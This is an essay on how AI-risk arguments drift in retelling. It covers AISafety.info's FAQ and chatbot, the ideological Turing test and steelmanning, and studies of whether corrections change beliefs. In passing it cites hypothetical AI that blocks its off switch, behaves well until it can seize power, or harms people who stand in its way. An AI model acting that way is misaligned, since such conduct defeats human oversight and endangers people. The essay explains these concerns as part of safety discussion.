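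After two fellowships, the team announced the site to LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*. The site had 280 answers online and hundreds more in draft. The team asked first where its answers were "factually or logically wrong, especially in non-obvious ways". The replies on LessWrong were mostly about clarity and layout. One reader, who was not an AI expert, quoted the opening line about AI systems growing "increasingly capable" and asked, "Capable of what?" A team member agreed that the passage needed more text and links, and explained that an introduction for every kind of reader has to balance gaps in the argument against length.

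The site has grown slowly since then. An undated repost of one of its articles, *What are some other introductions to AI safety?*, put the total at more than 300. The project was still active in 2026. Alignment Research Feed, which lists new writing on the subject, included an AISafety.info article dated 26 February. According to a copy of the home page from 20 March, stored in Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info*, the team was asking visitors to take a three-minute survey to help set its priorities. In an undated appeal for donations, AISafety.info said it was down to a "skeleton crew" and spending $6,000 a month instead of the usual $12,000.

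Published visitor figures are old. Kaas reported 15,000 unique visitors over 30 days in 2023, before the team had promoted the site much, and warned that the number was a poor guide to longer-term traffic. Around the same time, the team reported about 20,000 visitors a month across several web addresses. Neither figure shows how many visitors read an answer to the end or arrived believing something the answer corrects.

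### A chatbot with a library

The team added a chatbot for questions that its few hundred answers don't cover. The developers' April 2023 slides, *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot*, quoted a $5,000 bounty for a conversational agent that would be "speed running everyone through the bad alignment bingo". The "bingo" apparently referred to the mistaken ideas that newcomers keep bringing up.

*AI Safety Chatbot* describes a program that answers questions using a collection of texts about alignment, rather than relying only on a language model's training. The developers collected books, papers and blog posts and split them into passages of fixed size. The program turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone types a question, it finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, gives them to a language model and instructs the model to write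 an answer with citations. Readers can follow the citations to the original texts. This is useful in disputes over what somebody said, because an answer without citations would be another retelling.

Citations don't guarantee accuracy, and the developers warned that the chatbot could still make things up. Splitting texts into fixed-length passages could also separate a claim from its conditions. If one passage described Ruiz's robot blocking its off switch, but only the passage before it mentioned the reward for speed, the model could cite her essay correctly and still produce the columnist's version.

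The choice of texts matters too. The chatbot grew out of an earlier program, AlignmentSearch. Its developers, Lemoine, Lemoine and Lee, removed LessWrong posts with negative karma (more votes against than for) to stop the program from "parroting back foolishness". This is an easy way to remove nonsense, but it could also remove unpopular criticism, which people would want to see if they were checking how fairly a community describes its critics.

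In the summer of 2024, someone on the project watched two months of screen recordings to see how people used the chatbot. The resulting notes, *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, describe many visits as "fleetingly brief". Some people picked a suggested question and seemed to read the answer, but fewer asked another. Only a handful of questions came from sincere outsiders. One visitor, in São Paulo, asked why a superintelligent AI wouldn't just change its objective to something easier, a question Bostrom had tried to answer in 2003. The reviewer found the chatbot's replies to these outsiders satisfactory.

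The recordings also showed someone typing "What is instrumental convergence?" by hand and getting an answer written by the chatbot, although the editors had already written one. In a later description, *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the team said that Stampy gives the human-written answer when there is one and generates its own only when there isn't.

### An answer about conscious or evil machines

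One of the most common drifted versions of AI risk is that machines will wake up, become conscious and turn against us. Some headlines attributed a fear of self-aware machines to Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, whose warnings hadn't mentioned consciousness. AISafety.info's editors have answered this at least twice. The earlier version is *Is AI safety about systems becoming malevolent or conscious?*, and the newer one, from a test copy of the site, is *Is the worry that AI will become malevolent or conscious?*

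| | Earlier version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Denies that the concern is about AI becoming conscious, turning evil or hating us | Makes much the same denial, then gives the actual concern in the next sentence |
| Actual concern | AI that is very good at achieving its goals and indifferent to what we value | The same, with more about how such an AI might behave |
| Sources | Two quotations from the computer scientist Stuart Russell | None |
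| What fiction gets right | Nothing, except that villains make good stories | Four "vague similarities" to what researchers worry about |
| Disagreement | Experts "generally" aren't worried about villainous AI | No mention of researchers who disagree |

Both versions begin with the false claim to deny it. The newer version at least gives the correct claim immediately, while the earlier one didn't state it in full until the last paragraph. Psychologists have tested whether starting with the false claim is a good idea, and their experiments belong with the other evidence on corrections.

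The newer version is also fairer to people who believe the film plot. It acknowledges that AI could become much more intelligent in a short time, begin to act on its own instead of waiting for questions, and learn what it is and who made it. An AI with goals incompatible with ours might also behave well until it saw a chance to seize power. People who call all this "waking up" are describing real possibilities, but the newer version argues that none of it clearly involves subjective experience, or having feelings. For example, a program can become an agent because somebody puts it in a loop and keeps asking it to find and carry out the best decision, and it isn't clear why the loop would make it feel anything.

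Dropping Russell was a loss because readers of the earlier version could see a named researcher saying that "the primary concern is not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make good decisions, and could check whether the editors had represented him fairly. The editors mostly had. Their statement that the concern is not based on consciousness at all is stronger than Russell's first quotation, but in the second he wrote that dangerous systems "need not be 'conscious'". Neither quotation is about evil or hatred, so for that half of the answer readers had to rely on the editors' account of what experts think.

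The editors aim to do more than this where researchers substantially disagree. *What is this site about?* says that the site reflects the views of AI safety researchers in general, but that the editors try to present all the major positions on such questions. They may have decided that there isn't enough disagreement here to mention. Researchers do disagree about whether a computer could be conscious, and a separate answer, *Are AIs conscious?*, mentions philosophers who think that everything is conscious. But someone can hold almost any view on that and still accept that an AI would be dangerous because of its plans, not its feelings.

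A harder objection is that an AI might need to be conscious to be intelligent enough to threaten anyone. If so, every dangerous AI would be conscious, and people who worry about machines becoming conscious would be watching for a useful warning sign. The answer would still hold, because the danger would still come from the AI's abilities and goals, but consciousness and danger would be less separate than the editors suggest. They don't discuss this possibility.

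The editors also take a side in the paperclip dispute, perhaps unintentionally. The newer version describes an AI that will "end up with" goals "mostly unrelated to humans and their values". That fits Yudkowsky's later account, in which nobody chose the AI's goal, better than the factory story.

### How other references handle the same claim

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, has a page that pairs myths about AI with facts. In *What is AI?*, a version of its introduction to AI, the institute wrote that "most researchers agree" a superintelligent AI is unlikely to feel love or hate, and that there is no reason to expect it to become deliberately kind or malevolent. It also acknowledged that some people doubt such an AI will ever exist and others are sure it would be beneficial. In January 2025, the institute titled a video *AI Doesn't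 Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous*, so that even people who didn't watch it would see the correction.

Pairing myths with facts works best when the myth is short and plainly wrong. It would have been a poor way to correct the story about "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". The myth could reasonably be written as "MIRI expected AI to misunderstand us", but the matching fact would have to explain what MIRI did expect to be difficult, and Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree about that.

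Scott Alexander took a different approach in his 2016 *Superintelligence FAQ*, working through the whole case in order. Readers who start at the beginning get an argument that is clearly his, instead of a collection of answers. But parts of it have dated badly. To explain a "moderate takeoff", in which AI goes from below human level to far above it fairly quickly, Alexander asked readers to imagine that AI in 2020 was much like AI in 2016, "good at a few simple games", and that over the next thirty years it made some academically interesting gains and got better at tasks such as machine translation. He meant this as an illustration, not a forecast, but readers today have to work out which parts of the FAQ still apply.

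Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, with a large set of questions and answers online. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?* begins, "Not necessarily, and this seems like a separate topic." They point out that the book doesn't discuss machine consciousness, then ask what the reader means by the word. People who wonder whether a dog is conscious may be asking whether it really understands things, knows that it exists, or has experiences. Someone who fears "conscious" AI may have any of these in mind, but a machine that understands its situation is much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares worry about than one that feels pain.

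*Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, a longer discussion on the same site, takes up the objection that AISafety.info's editors left out. The writers suspect it is a mistake to think that an AI must be conscious in the way humans are to be effective, and compare this to assuming that robotic arms must be soft and full of blood because ours are. The computer Deep Blue didn't need to be conscious to beat the world chess champion in 1997. A sceptic could answer that chess is a narrow skill and taking over the world might be different, so the example shows only that some superhuman performance doesn't require consciousness.

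These references also differ in whose views they are meant to report. The book's website can give its authors' own views, so its answers can clarify the book. But citing the website's long discussion of consciousness as an argument from the book would be a mistake, because the book has no such argument. Alexander speaks for himself. AISafety.info and the Future of Life Institute describe what researchers in general think, which is more useful to a newcomer but much harder to check. Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize complained that people worried about AI have no standard argument, and an answer that begins "the worry is" can suggest that they do.

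### Old answers, rival answers and advocates

In their list of other introductions, AISafety.info's editors warn that some are more than five years old and that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has little about modern deep learning. When they repost their own articles elsewhere, as they did with *Advanced AI is a big deal even if we don’t lose control*, they tell readers that the most up-to-date version is on the site. The same precaution would have helped readers of the reposted Inc article about AI 2027. The site's newer answer about consciousness names GPT-5.1 and dates two of its claims to 2025. These details make the answer more concrete, but they also mean that somebody will have to revise it soon.

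The launch announcement expressed the hope that AISafety.info would become "the go-to reference", and the fellowship advertisement promised "canonical living documents". But several references now have the same aim, and some of AISafety.info's own answers overlap. In August 2024, one of its editors noted that the site had separate answers on why an AI would do bad things, why a superintelligence might be hostile and why it might be dangerous, all dealing with the same question. The editor recommended merging the answers or making them clearly distinct. The overlap does no harm while the answers agree, but each has its own document, so correcting one won't change the others.

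Most of the people who write these references believe that the danger is real. AISafety.info's editors say they aim to inform people about the risk of extinction, not to advocate any particular policy, but they don't promise to be neutral about the risk itself. The March 2026 home page opened with "Smarter-than-human AI may come soon" and "It could lead to human extinction", and visitors who weren't convinced could click on "I need more arguments". The team has also worked with the Campaign for AI Safety and wants some readers to join the field. The editors' views don't make an answer wrong, and people who hold a view are often best placed to explain it. But they also have a reason to present its most defensible form as what everyone meant all along.

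AISafety.info's maintainers keep a page of arguments that AI safety might be less important than they think. In the 2023 application, they admitted that the project could do harm if views common among AI safety researchers turned out to be wrong. They also worried that readers might become convinced that AI will be very powerful but not that it will be hard to control, in which case the project itself would have created a new distorted version of the argument. A note in the working document for the site's "about" page recorded a plan to tell readers who writes the answers and who pays for them. The home page now names Miles and the charity that hosts the project.

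An FAQ also depends on readers having the right question. Someone who is certain that AI risk is a story about evil robots has no reason to look it up, and someone who has read that Yudkowsky's old essay was a failed prediction may never wonder whether it was. AISafety.info's designers tried to get around this by showing related questions whenever a reader opens an answer, and by suggesting questions for the chatbot. This seems to help a little, since visitors in the 2024 recordings who asked a second question almost always chose one the site had suggested. One suggestion on the March 2026 home page was "Are AIs conscious?", which could lead someone who had never doubted the film version to an explanation of why the danger doesn't depend on consciousness.

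## Steelmanning and other norms for restating an opponent's argument

AISafety.info can only help people who visit it, and a critic who never looks anything up will go on attacking whatever version of an argument they heard. Some communities therefore expect critics to give a good restatement of an opponent's argument before attacking it. There are at least four norms for doing this: the principle of charity, Rapoport's rules, the ideological Turing test and steelmanning. Applying each of them to the same sentence can produce four different arguments, though people often treat the norms as interchangeable.

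Suppose Lena says, "AI will kill us because someone tells it to make paperclips." The argument has changed in retelling, since nobody orders paperclips in either of the 2003 texts. Tom thinks the worry is silly but wants to answer her fairly.

### One sentence restated four ways

The philosopher Neil Wilson named the principle of charity in 1959. To work out whom a speaker means by a name, he suggested choosing the person who makes most of the speaker's statements true. If a man says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon and married Boudica, he probably means Julius Caesar, because two of those statements are true of Caesar and only one is true of Boudica's husband. W. V. Quine applied the idea to translation, arguing that a translation is probably wrong if it makes people seem to believe obvious absurdities. Donald Davidson went further and argued that we can't understand anybody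 without taking most of their beliefs to be true.

In everyday arguments, charity means giving the speaker the benefit of the doubt when their words are ambiguous. Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018) limits it to cases where a listener has to choose among plausible interpretations. Lena might be predicting a disaster with actual paperclips, or she might be using them as an example. Tom would choose the example:

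> If someone gives a powerful AI a badly chosen order, such as making paperclips, it could kill us while carrying it out.

He can't replace the order with an accident of training, because "someone tells it" clearly means an order. His version is more sensible than Lena's, but it differs just as much from the original.

Rapoport's rules come from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who credited them to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The economist Noah Smith quotes them in Noahpinion's *Against steelmanning*. Before criticizing anything, you should restate your opponent's position so well that they say, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." You should then list the points on which you agree and mention anything you have learned. Tom might say:

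> You think that an order always leaves out most of what we care about and that a powerful AI would exploit the gaps. I agree that nobody could list every exception. I hadn't realized how harmless the order could sound.

After that, he may object that an AI clever enough to take over the world would know that nobody wants endless paperclips. Lena may well be delighted with his summary, but her approval only shows that he has understood her version of the argument, and she may never have read Bostrom.

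The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in a post on Econlib (2011). Another economist, Paul Krugman, had claimed that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. Caplan suggested finding out. In Alan Turing's original test, a computer tries to pass for a human. In Caplan's, a critic tries "to state opposing views as clearly and persuasively as their proponents". What Tom should say therefore depends on who is judging. If the judges are Lena's friends, he should tell the factory story. If they share Yudkowsky's later view, he would do better with:

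> We don't know how to choose what an AI ends up wanting. Training could leave it with a goal nobody picked, and it might kill us because we were in its way.

LessWrong's *Steelmanning* defines the last norm as constructing the strongest possible version of a view or argument. Tom is now free to change whatever he thinks is weak:

> Companies will give their AIs sensible orders, such as cutting costs, rather than orders to maximize paperclips. But any company that slows its AI down to check for harm will lose business to one that doesn't, so the harm could build up until nobody can stop it.

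This argument doesn't depend on anyone being foolish enough to order endless paperclips, or on a single AI taking over the world. But Lena didn't make it, and neither did Bostrom or Yudkowsky in their 2003 passages about paperclips. A steelman can be an argument that nobody has ever made.

| Norm | What Tom tries to get right | Who can judge whether he has | Why AI is dangerous in his version |
|---|---|---|---|
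| Principle of charity | What Lena most plausibly meant | Lena | Someone gives it a bad order |
| Rapoport's rules | Lena's position, put better than she put it | Lena | Someone gives it an order with gaps |
| Ideological Turing test | What people on the other side believe | Those people | It depends on which people |
| Steelmanning | The strongest argument he can build | Tom | Companies compete |

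Only the ideological Turing test directly tests whether someone knows what the other side believes. A charitable listener assumes the more reasonable meaning, and so will misread anyone who meant the less reasonable one. Rapoport's first rule comes close, because the opponent has to approve the restatement, but people may also approve an argument that is better than their own.

In practice, the names overlap. In *Daniel Dennett’s 4 rules for a good debate*, Thomson presents Dennett's list under the heading of the steel man. Some people insist that a steelman doesn't count unless the other person accepts it, which would make it much the same as Rapoport's first rule. In the Wikipedia definition Smith quotes, steelmanning is an application of charity, but it also means addressing the strongest form of an argument even if nobody explicitly presented it. So when someone claims to have steelmanned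 an opponent, it helps to ask whether they were trying to report the opponent's argument or improve it.

### Who has tried the test

Caplan described how his test might work. He would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, liberal readers would question all six for an hour, and the readers would then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, and whoever fooled more voters would win. If an imitation were so good that voters could only guess, one in six would still pick the impostor by luck, so the share of voters fooled would be about

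5 ÷ 6 ≈ 83%.

A score far below that would show that the voters had noticed something. Caplan offered to bet that he would beat Krugman.

Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, made an informal attempt within days by writing liberal arguments on his blog. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), he reported that more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. But they knew he was a libertarian and were looking for mistakes, so he suggested repeating it under controlled conditions. He also thought he had used too little of the aggressive rhetoric his readers expected. This is a weakness in the test, because a critic could fail for writing in the wrong style despite understanding the argument perfectly, or pass through good mimicry without understanding much.

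We can learn little from Somin's attempt about whether restating an opponent's view makes critics more accurate, and nothing about whether it makes them more persuasive. Smith calls persuasion an empirical question and says that a show of charity might make an opponent more willing to listen, or might not. None of this evidence concerns AI risk. A comparable trial would put one sceptic among five people who worry about AI, with others who worry about it as the judges. The organizers would first have to decide whose worry counted, because if Barnett and his colleagues are right that there is no standard argument, the judges might mistake one of the worried participants for the sceptic.

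Caplan also thought the results could be evidence about who was right. He reasoned that a position is more likely to be correct if almost everyone who learns to explain it comes to agree with it, and less likely if people can explain it accurately and still reject it. He admitted that this was an imperfect guide, especially to unusual views, and AI risk illustrates the problem. People who find the first argument they hear plausible are more likely to keep reading, so most of those who could pass the test might be believers even if the argument were weak.

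### The case for improving an argument

The idea of improving an opponent's argument is older than the term "steelmanning". Steven Kaas, who later led AISafety.info's writers, wrote in 2008 that people who want to be on the right side of a dispute will refute their opponents' arguments, but if you want to produce truth, "you will fix your opponents' arguments for them." In *Better Disagreement*, Luke Muehlhauser shared a ranking of ways to disagree that began with name-calling and ended with a level added by Kaas's blog, improving an argument before refuting it. By May 2012, *6 Tips for Productive Arguments* said that LessWrong readers would stop having a side if they changed their minds quickly and would "steel-man everything".

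The most obvious benefit of steelmanning is that it keeps people from dismissing a position after refuting a weak argument for it. If Tom refutes Lena's sentence, he has learned only that one argument for worrying about AI is bad. There may be a good one that she didn't know or couldn't put into words. Law teachers face a similar problem, because judges sometimes defend a sound decision badly. For this reason, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy recommends steelmanning as a supplement to reading cases. Its author sometimes sets exam questions that require students to write up both sides.

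Zack Davis made a stronger claim in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). He is usually more interested in how the world works than in what other people believe about it. If a bad criticism of his ideas could be repaired to expose a real weakness, he wants to know about the weakness. He compares this to programming, where people routinely modify a colleague's suggestion before accepting it and don't need a special word for doing so.

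On this view, the improved argument often matters more than the original. If Tom wants to know whether AI is dangerous, he should care more about whether competition between companies could cause a disaster than about who said what about paperclips in 2003. But if he is writing an article called "Why the paperclip argument fails", the original matters a great deal, because refuting an argument of his own wouldn't support the title.

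*In favor of steelmanning* (Addison, 2023) describes a private use for steelmanning. Suppose a friend notices that you are sad and tells you to get a dog. You don't much like dogs, and the friend's description of how joyful they are doesn't persuade you. But the friend also mentions that having a dog lying nearby makes the house feel less empty, and you realize that you should get a cat. Someone trying to pass the friend's ideological Turing test might have focused on the joy and missed the point about the empty house. Addison advises people to treat a steelman as "a fanfiction of your idea" and to say clearly that it is their own spin.

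Rob Miles, the founder of AISafety.info, replied that he also uses steelmanning to attack particularly bad arguments. He repairs each flaw as he finds it, then shows that the repaired version still fails. He admitted that this isn't truth-seeking and said that anyone who tries it had better be right.

### The case against

At least three critics have published pieces titled "Against Steelmanning". Ozy Brennan's 2016 blog post seems to have been the first, and Smith credits it with the point that a steelman can easily turn into a straw man. Critics are poor judges of the best case for a view they reject. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *In favor of steelmanning* recalled that Brennan had illustrated this with a Marxist and a liberal. The commenter explained that a person who rewrites an argument in whatever form seems strongest to them can remove the insight it was built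 on.

Smith uses his own opposition to mass deportation from the United States as an example. If he had to argue for it honestly, he might say that it would make room for more legal immigration. Most supporters of mass deportation don't want more legal immigration, so they would suspect him of choosing a weak argument on purpose.

Tom's steelman has the same weakness. He dropped the idea of an AI with its own worthless goal, perhaps because it struck him as science fiction, and told a story about business competition instead, which he found easier to believe. Yudkowsky would probably say Tom had removed the main point.

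*ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (Bensinger, 2022) collects several years of complaints about steelmanning, some from people whose arguments others had tried to improve. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in 2017 that steelman versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Yudkowsky said that steelmanning usually weakens an argument, and he recommended the ideological Turing test for conversations with anyone you respect.

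Yudkowsky did accept one use for steelmanning, which was to protect people from "dismissing AGI after reading a media argument". Tom is in a similar position because he has heard only Lena's version. Imagining a smarter one might stop him from deciding that everyone who worries about AI is confused. But a reader of Addison's post pointed out that the time might be better spent looking up a stronger version somebody has already written. Tom could read the paperclip passages in Bostrom's paper in a few minutes.

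Bensinger accepts steelmanning as a way to think of new ideas but objects to making it a standard part of arguments. He argues that what another person believes is a factual question, and that people answer it badly when they are trying to be generous. He wants critics to pass a version of the ideological Turing test that ignores jargon and style, which would deal with one of the difficulties Somin raises.

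He is more critical of charity, because people use the word both for working out what someone meant and for improving it. He noticed that this confusion can let people drop a false view and say they had meant the more reasonable one all along. If Ruiz had written that robots will always block their off switches, a charitable reader might suggest that she meant "may", and she could agree and call the change a clarification instead of admitting a mistake.

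Davis answered that the ideological Turing test should be niche instead. He couldn't pass one for Islam or extrasensory perception and doesn't think he needs to, because he already has strong reasons to doubt both. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass one for his views before they speak up, since that would make it harder for them to tell him about his errors. This is a real drawback in debates about AI, where a newcomer may have a sound objection without knowing what "mesa-optimizer" means. But Davis agreed that some people who think they are improving an argument are making it worse, and that the right remedy is to ask them to state the original first.

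In a later review of his own post, Davis complained that the community had gone from expecting people interested in truth to fix their opponents' arguments in 2008 to Yudkowsky reminding people in 2017 that he and Karnofsky were on record against the practice. One commenter, who admitted after a quick rereading that they could not pass Davis's own ideological Turing test, replied that steelmanning is best for positions and the ideological Turing test is best for people, when you want to persuade or negotiate with a particular person. This distinction seems right, and it removes most of the disagreement.

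### The iron man fallacy

Karnofsky objected to steelmen of his own arguments, but improving an argument can also be unfair to other people. The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey call this the iron man fallacy. Their conference paper *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) describes one speaker replacing another's indefensible argument with a defensible one, often for the benefit of an audience. They don't think this is always wrong, since a teacher may turn a student's clumsy remark into a good objection to show the student how to make one.

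Their clearest case of abuse comes from a 2012 television interview. Lesley Stahl of CBS brought up that President Reagan had once raised taxes, and Eric Cantor, a Republican leader in Congress, denied that Reagan had ever done so. A blogger then defended Cantor by saying that tax rates were much lower by 1986 than when Reagan took office, and accused Stahl of dishonesty. The blogger's claim was much easier to defend than Cantor's, but it was a different claim, and Stahl was right that Reagan had raised taxes.

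The same thing could happen to Tom. Suppose a bystander hears his objection to Lena and says that Tom is attacking a straw man, since the paperclip maximizer is really about training that produces a goal nobody chose. That accusation would be wrong because Tom answered what Lena said. The bystander could have avoided misrepresenting Tom or Lena by just pointing out that Yudkowsky tells a different story.

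Aikin and Casey suggest that improving an argument is a mistake if the effort is clearly unlikely to produce anything useful, or would take time that more important questions need. It is also a mistake if it encourages the speaker to keep arguing badly, or makes earlier critics seem to have attacked a straw man. In *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (2016), they use this fallacy to mark the limits of open-mindedness. The philosopher James Freeman largely agreed with their thesis but disliked their examples, as they reported in The Non Sequitur's *OSSA Day 3*.

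The test about earlier critics is the most useful of these, because anyone can check it by looking up what the critics were answering. The test about arguments that lead nowhere is easier to abuse. A sceptic who already thinks AI risk is nonsense could use it to avoid looking for a better argument than Lena's.

### When a restatement recovers the source claim

None of these norms requires Tom to read anything. Charity can recover the source claim if the retelling is vague and the reasonable interpretation happens to match the original. It can't help with Lena's sentence, which is clear but wrong about where the goal comes from. Rapoport's rules would work better if Tom were talking to Bostrom, who could correct him.

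A steelman can match the source's claim by luck. If Tom had taken the strongest version of Lena's worry to be that a superintelligence could be extremely capable and want something worthless, he would have matched the claim in both 2003 texts. But he couldn't have known this without checking, and his argument about competing companies would have felt just as much like an improvement.

That argument does no harm as long as he presents it as his own. It becomes another drifted version once somebody calls it "what the paperclip argument really says". Addison's advice to label a steelman helps at first, but labels tend to get lost, as the qualification in the squiggle maximizer note did. The risk is greatest in a canonical restatement, such as an FAQ. Its writer may improve an argument to be fair to it, and other people will then cite the improved version as the original.

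The ideological Turing test protects against this better than the other norms do, and it might have shortened the dispute over "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". Yudkowsky had recommended the test to others. If he had first tried to state Barnett's argument, he would probably have noticed that Barnett wasn't making the claim Yudkowsky was about to deny.

But the test measures what people believe now. If most people who worry about AI had learned the factory story, a critic could pass by repeating it to them and still be wrong about what was argued in 2003. The same limit applies when the judge is the argument's author. Someone who convinced Yudkowsky today that they understood the paperclip maximizer would have shown that they knew his current account. They would still have to compare it with his message to the Extropians list to find out whether he had changed his mind.

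## Experiments on whether corrections change beliefs

Corrections usually lower belief in a false claim without eliminating it, and researchers disagree about whether to call that a success. Suppose Tom tells Lena that nobody in Bostrom's 2003 paper orders paperclips. She might believe him and still, a week later, explain the danger of AI as a badly worded order. Psychologists have produced this kind of lapse in experiments for decades, mostly with invented news stories.

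### A fire in a warehouse

The standard experiment comes from Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, describe it in detail because they reran it online. People read 15 short messages about a warehouse fire. The sixth suggests that somebody carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. In the thirteenth, a police investigator reports that the closet was empty.

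To find out whether readers still believe there was paint, the experimenters ask indirect questions, such as what could have caused the explosions, and count the answers that rely on paint or gas. They also test whether readers remember the story and the correction.

Suppose people who never see the correction blame the paint or gas in five answers out of six. People who see it do so in three, and people whose version never mentioned paint do so in one. Then

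correction effect = 5 − 3 = 2,

continued influence = 3 − 1 = 2.

In Johnson and Seifert's first experiment, people who read the false claim and its correction remembered the story about as well as people who never read the claim, but they used the claim more often in their explanations. Correcting it immediately worked no better than correcting it later. This was surprising because one theory held that people fail to find all the conclusions they have already drawn from a false claim, and an immediate correction leaves less time to draw any.

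Psychologists often report such differences as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, repeated the experiment with 44 French speakers and got a *d* of 0.69, less than half the original 1.52. Readers divided points among possible answers, and those who had read the false claim gave 21.7 points out of 60 to answers that fitted it, compared with 15.8 from those who hadn't. People can suspect a closet without being misled, so mentioning the false cause doesn't always show that the false claim influenced them.

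*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) describes two main explanations for continued influence, in which people keep relying on misinformation after it has been corrected. One is that people want a complete story, and a correction can leave a gap in it, for example by removing the cause of a fire. The other is that the claim and the correction both stay in memory, and the claim comes to mind more easily. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), readers who got a detailed warning about the effect relied less on outdated information, but they still used it.

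If the first explanation is right, a correction should supply another cause. Connor Desai and Reimers told some readers that the fire was arson. Readers who got the correction blamed the paint and gas less often, whether or not they were told about the arson, but with only 78 participants, the researchers couldn't tell whether mentioning it made a difference. Tom could give Lena a cause to replace the order by adding that Bostrom blamed a mistake in designing the AI's goals.

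### An average that cancelled itself out

In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis that combined the results of earlier studies on debunking false claims about science. They concluded that attempts to debunk these claims were "on average, not successful". *Corrections are Effective for Science Misinformation*, the preprint of a critique, quotes their original result, an effect size (*d*) of 0.19 from 74 studies. Chan and Albarracín later found mistakes in their coding and lowered it to 0.11. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

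The figure was an average of the correction effect and the false belief that remained after the correction, which Chan and Albarracín entered as a negative number. In the warehouse example, the correction effect is +2 and the remaining influence is −2, so the average is zero even though the correction removed half of the false claim's influence.

The same thing happens with other numbers. If a false claim raises the score by *M* and the correction lowers it by *C*, then *M* − *C* remains, and

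average = [*C* − (*M* − *C*)] ÷ 2 = *C* − *M*/2.

The average is above zero only when the correction removes more than half the influence. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compared this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would wrongly suggest that the diet had done nothing.

Simmons separated the measurements in June 2025. The correction effect was 0.48 and persistence was −0.39. With equal numbers of each, the average would have been

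(0.48 − 0.39) ÷ 2 = 0.045,

and it reached 0.11 largely because the data contained more correction effects. The pooled result therefore depended partly on which measurement researchers had happened to choose.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, published in October in the same journal as the meta-analysis. In their reply, Chan and Albarracin (2025) reported a correction effect of 0.39. This differs from Simmons's 0.48 because he used a different statistical model, and it matches the size of his persistence figure only by coincidence.

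| Figure | Who calculated it | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | Chan and Albarracín, after fixing their data | Both measurements, with persistence counted as negative |
| 0.48 | Simmons | People who saw a correction and people who didn't |
| 0.39 | Chan and Albarracin | The same as the row above, using a different model |
| −0.39 | Simmons | People who saw a correction and people who never met the false claim |

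A correction effect of 0.39 means that corrected people's belief in the false claim is, on average, 0.39 standard deviations lower than uncorrected people's. If belief scores follow a normal distribution, about 65% of corrected people fall below the uncorrected average, compared with 50% if the correction had no effect. A correction can therefore count as effective even if most people's beliefs change little.

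Chan and Albarracín defended pooling. It let them use more of the evidence, because only 28% of the experiments provided both measurements, and their main aim was to find out when corrections work better or worse, not how well they work on average. They also found signs that researchers tend not to publish experiments in which corrections fail, or in which false beliefs fade, but the pooled results looked more balanced.

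The first is a good reason to compare kinds of correction, but it doesn't make the average easier to interpret. The last reason is weaker, because two sets of results with gaps on opposite sides can look balanced together even if their average measures nothing useful. But if failed corrections go unpublished, the true correction effect is probably smaller than 0.39, which is a problem for the critics too.

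Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the main results from the original data, but also found that the pooled effect became significant under different statistical methods. Simmons advised against citing even the separate averages, because the experiments differed too much to combine. The exact sizes of those averages deserve little trust, but the split between them is enough to show that "not successful" was a misleading summary.

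Chan and Albarracín were right that measuring only how much a correction reduces a false message's effect gives an incomplete picture. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections reduced the effects of positive and negative false messages equally, but the negative messages had influenced people more to begin with, so some of their effect remained.

### How other researchers retold it

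The dispute was also about how other papers had retold the meta-analysis. Of 52 papers citing it, Butler and colleagues counted 18 as saying that corrections have little or no effect on science misinformation. Chan and Albarracín checked the same papers and accepted only six. They rejected most of the others because, in their view, those papers were describing the "debunking effect", meaning the pooled average, and not the correction effect.

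Chan and Albarracín define debunking as showing a misconception to be false, rather than merely reducing belief in it, but readers probably won't make that distinction. One of the rejected papers says that debunking false information is "ineffective on average", and another recommends preparing people for false claims in advance because debunking seems relatively ineffective. Most people who read that debunking doesn't work will conclude that they shouldn't bother correcting anyone.

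Albarracín had also retold the result this way in a 2025 book chapter, where she and a co-author wrote that the effect of the correction "did not achieve statistical significance". That was true of the pooled average, but the correction effect in the reply is significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50. An article shared by Giving Compass went further and said that people believe the misinformation "as much before as after the debunk". The correction effect compares belief before and after the correction, and it shows that belief fell.

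The critics' count therefore seems closer to correct, though not all the citing papers were pessimistic. Ullrich Ecker, one of the critics, had cited the meta-analysis in 2023 as evidence that corrections are "at least somewhat effective". As with "inner alignment", the source used a familiar word in a special sense, and readers reasonably assumed the usual one. The paper defined the word, but Simmons pointed out that most readers would see the abstract.

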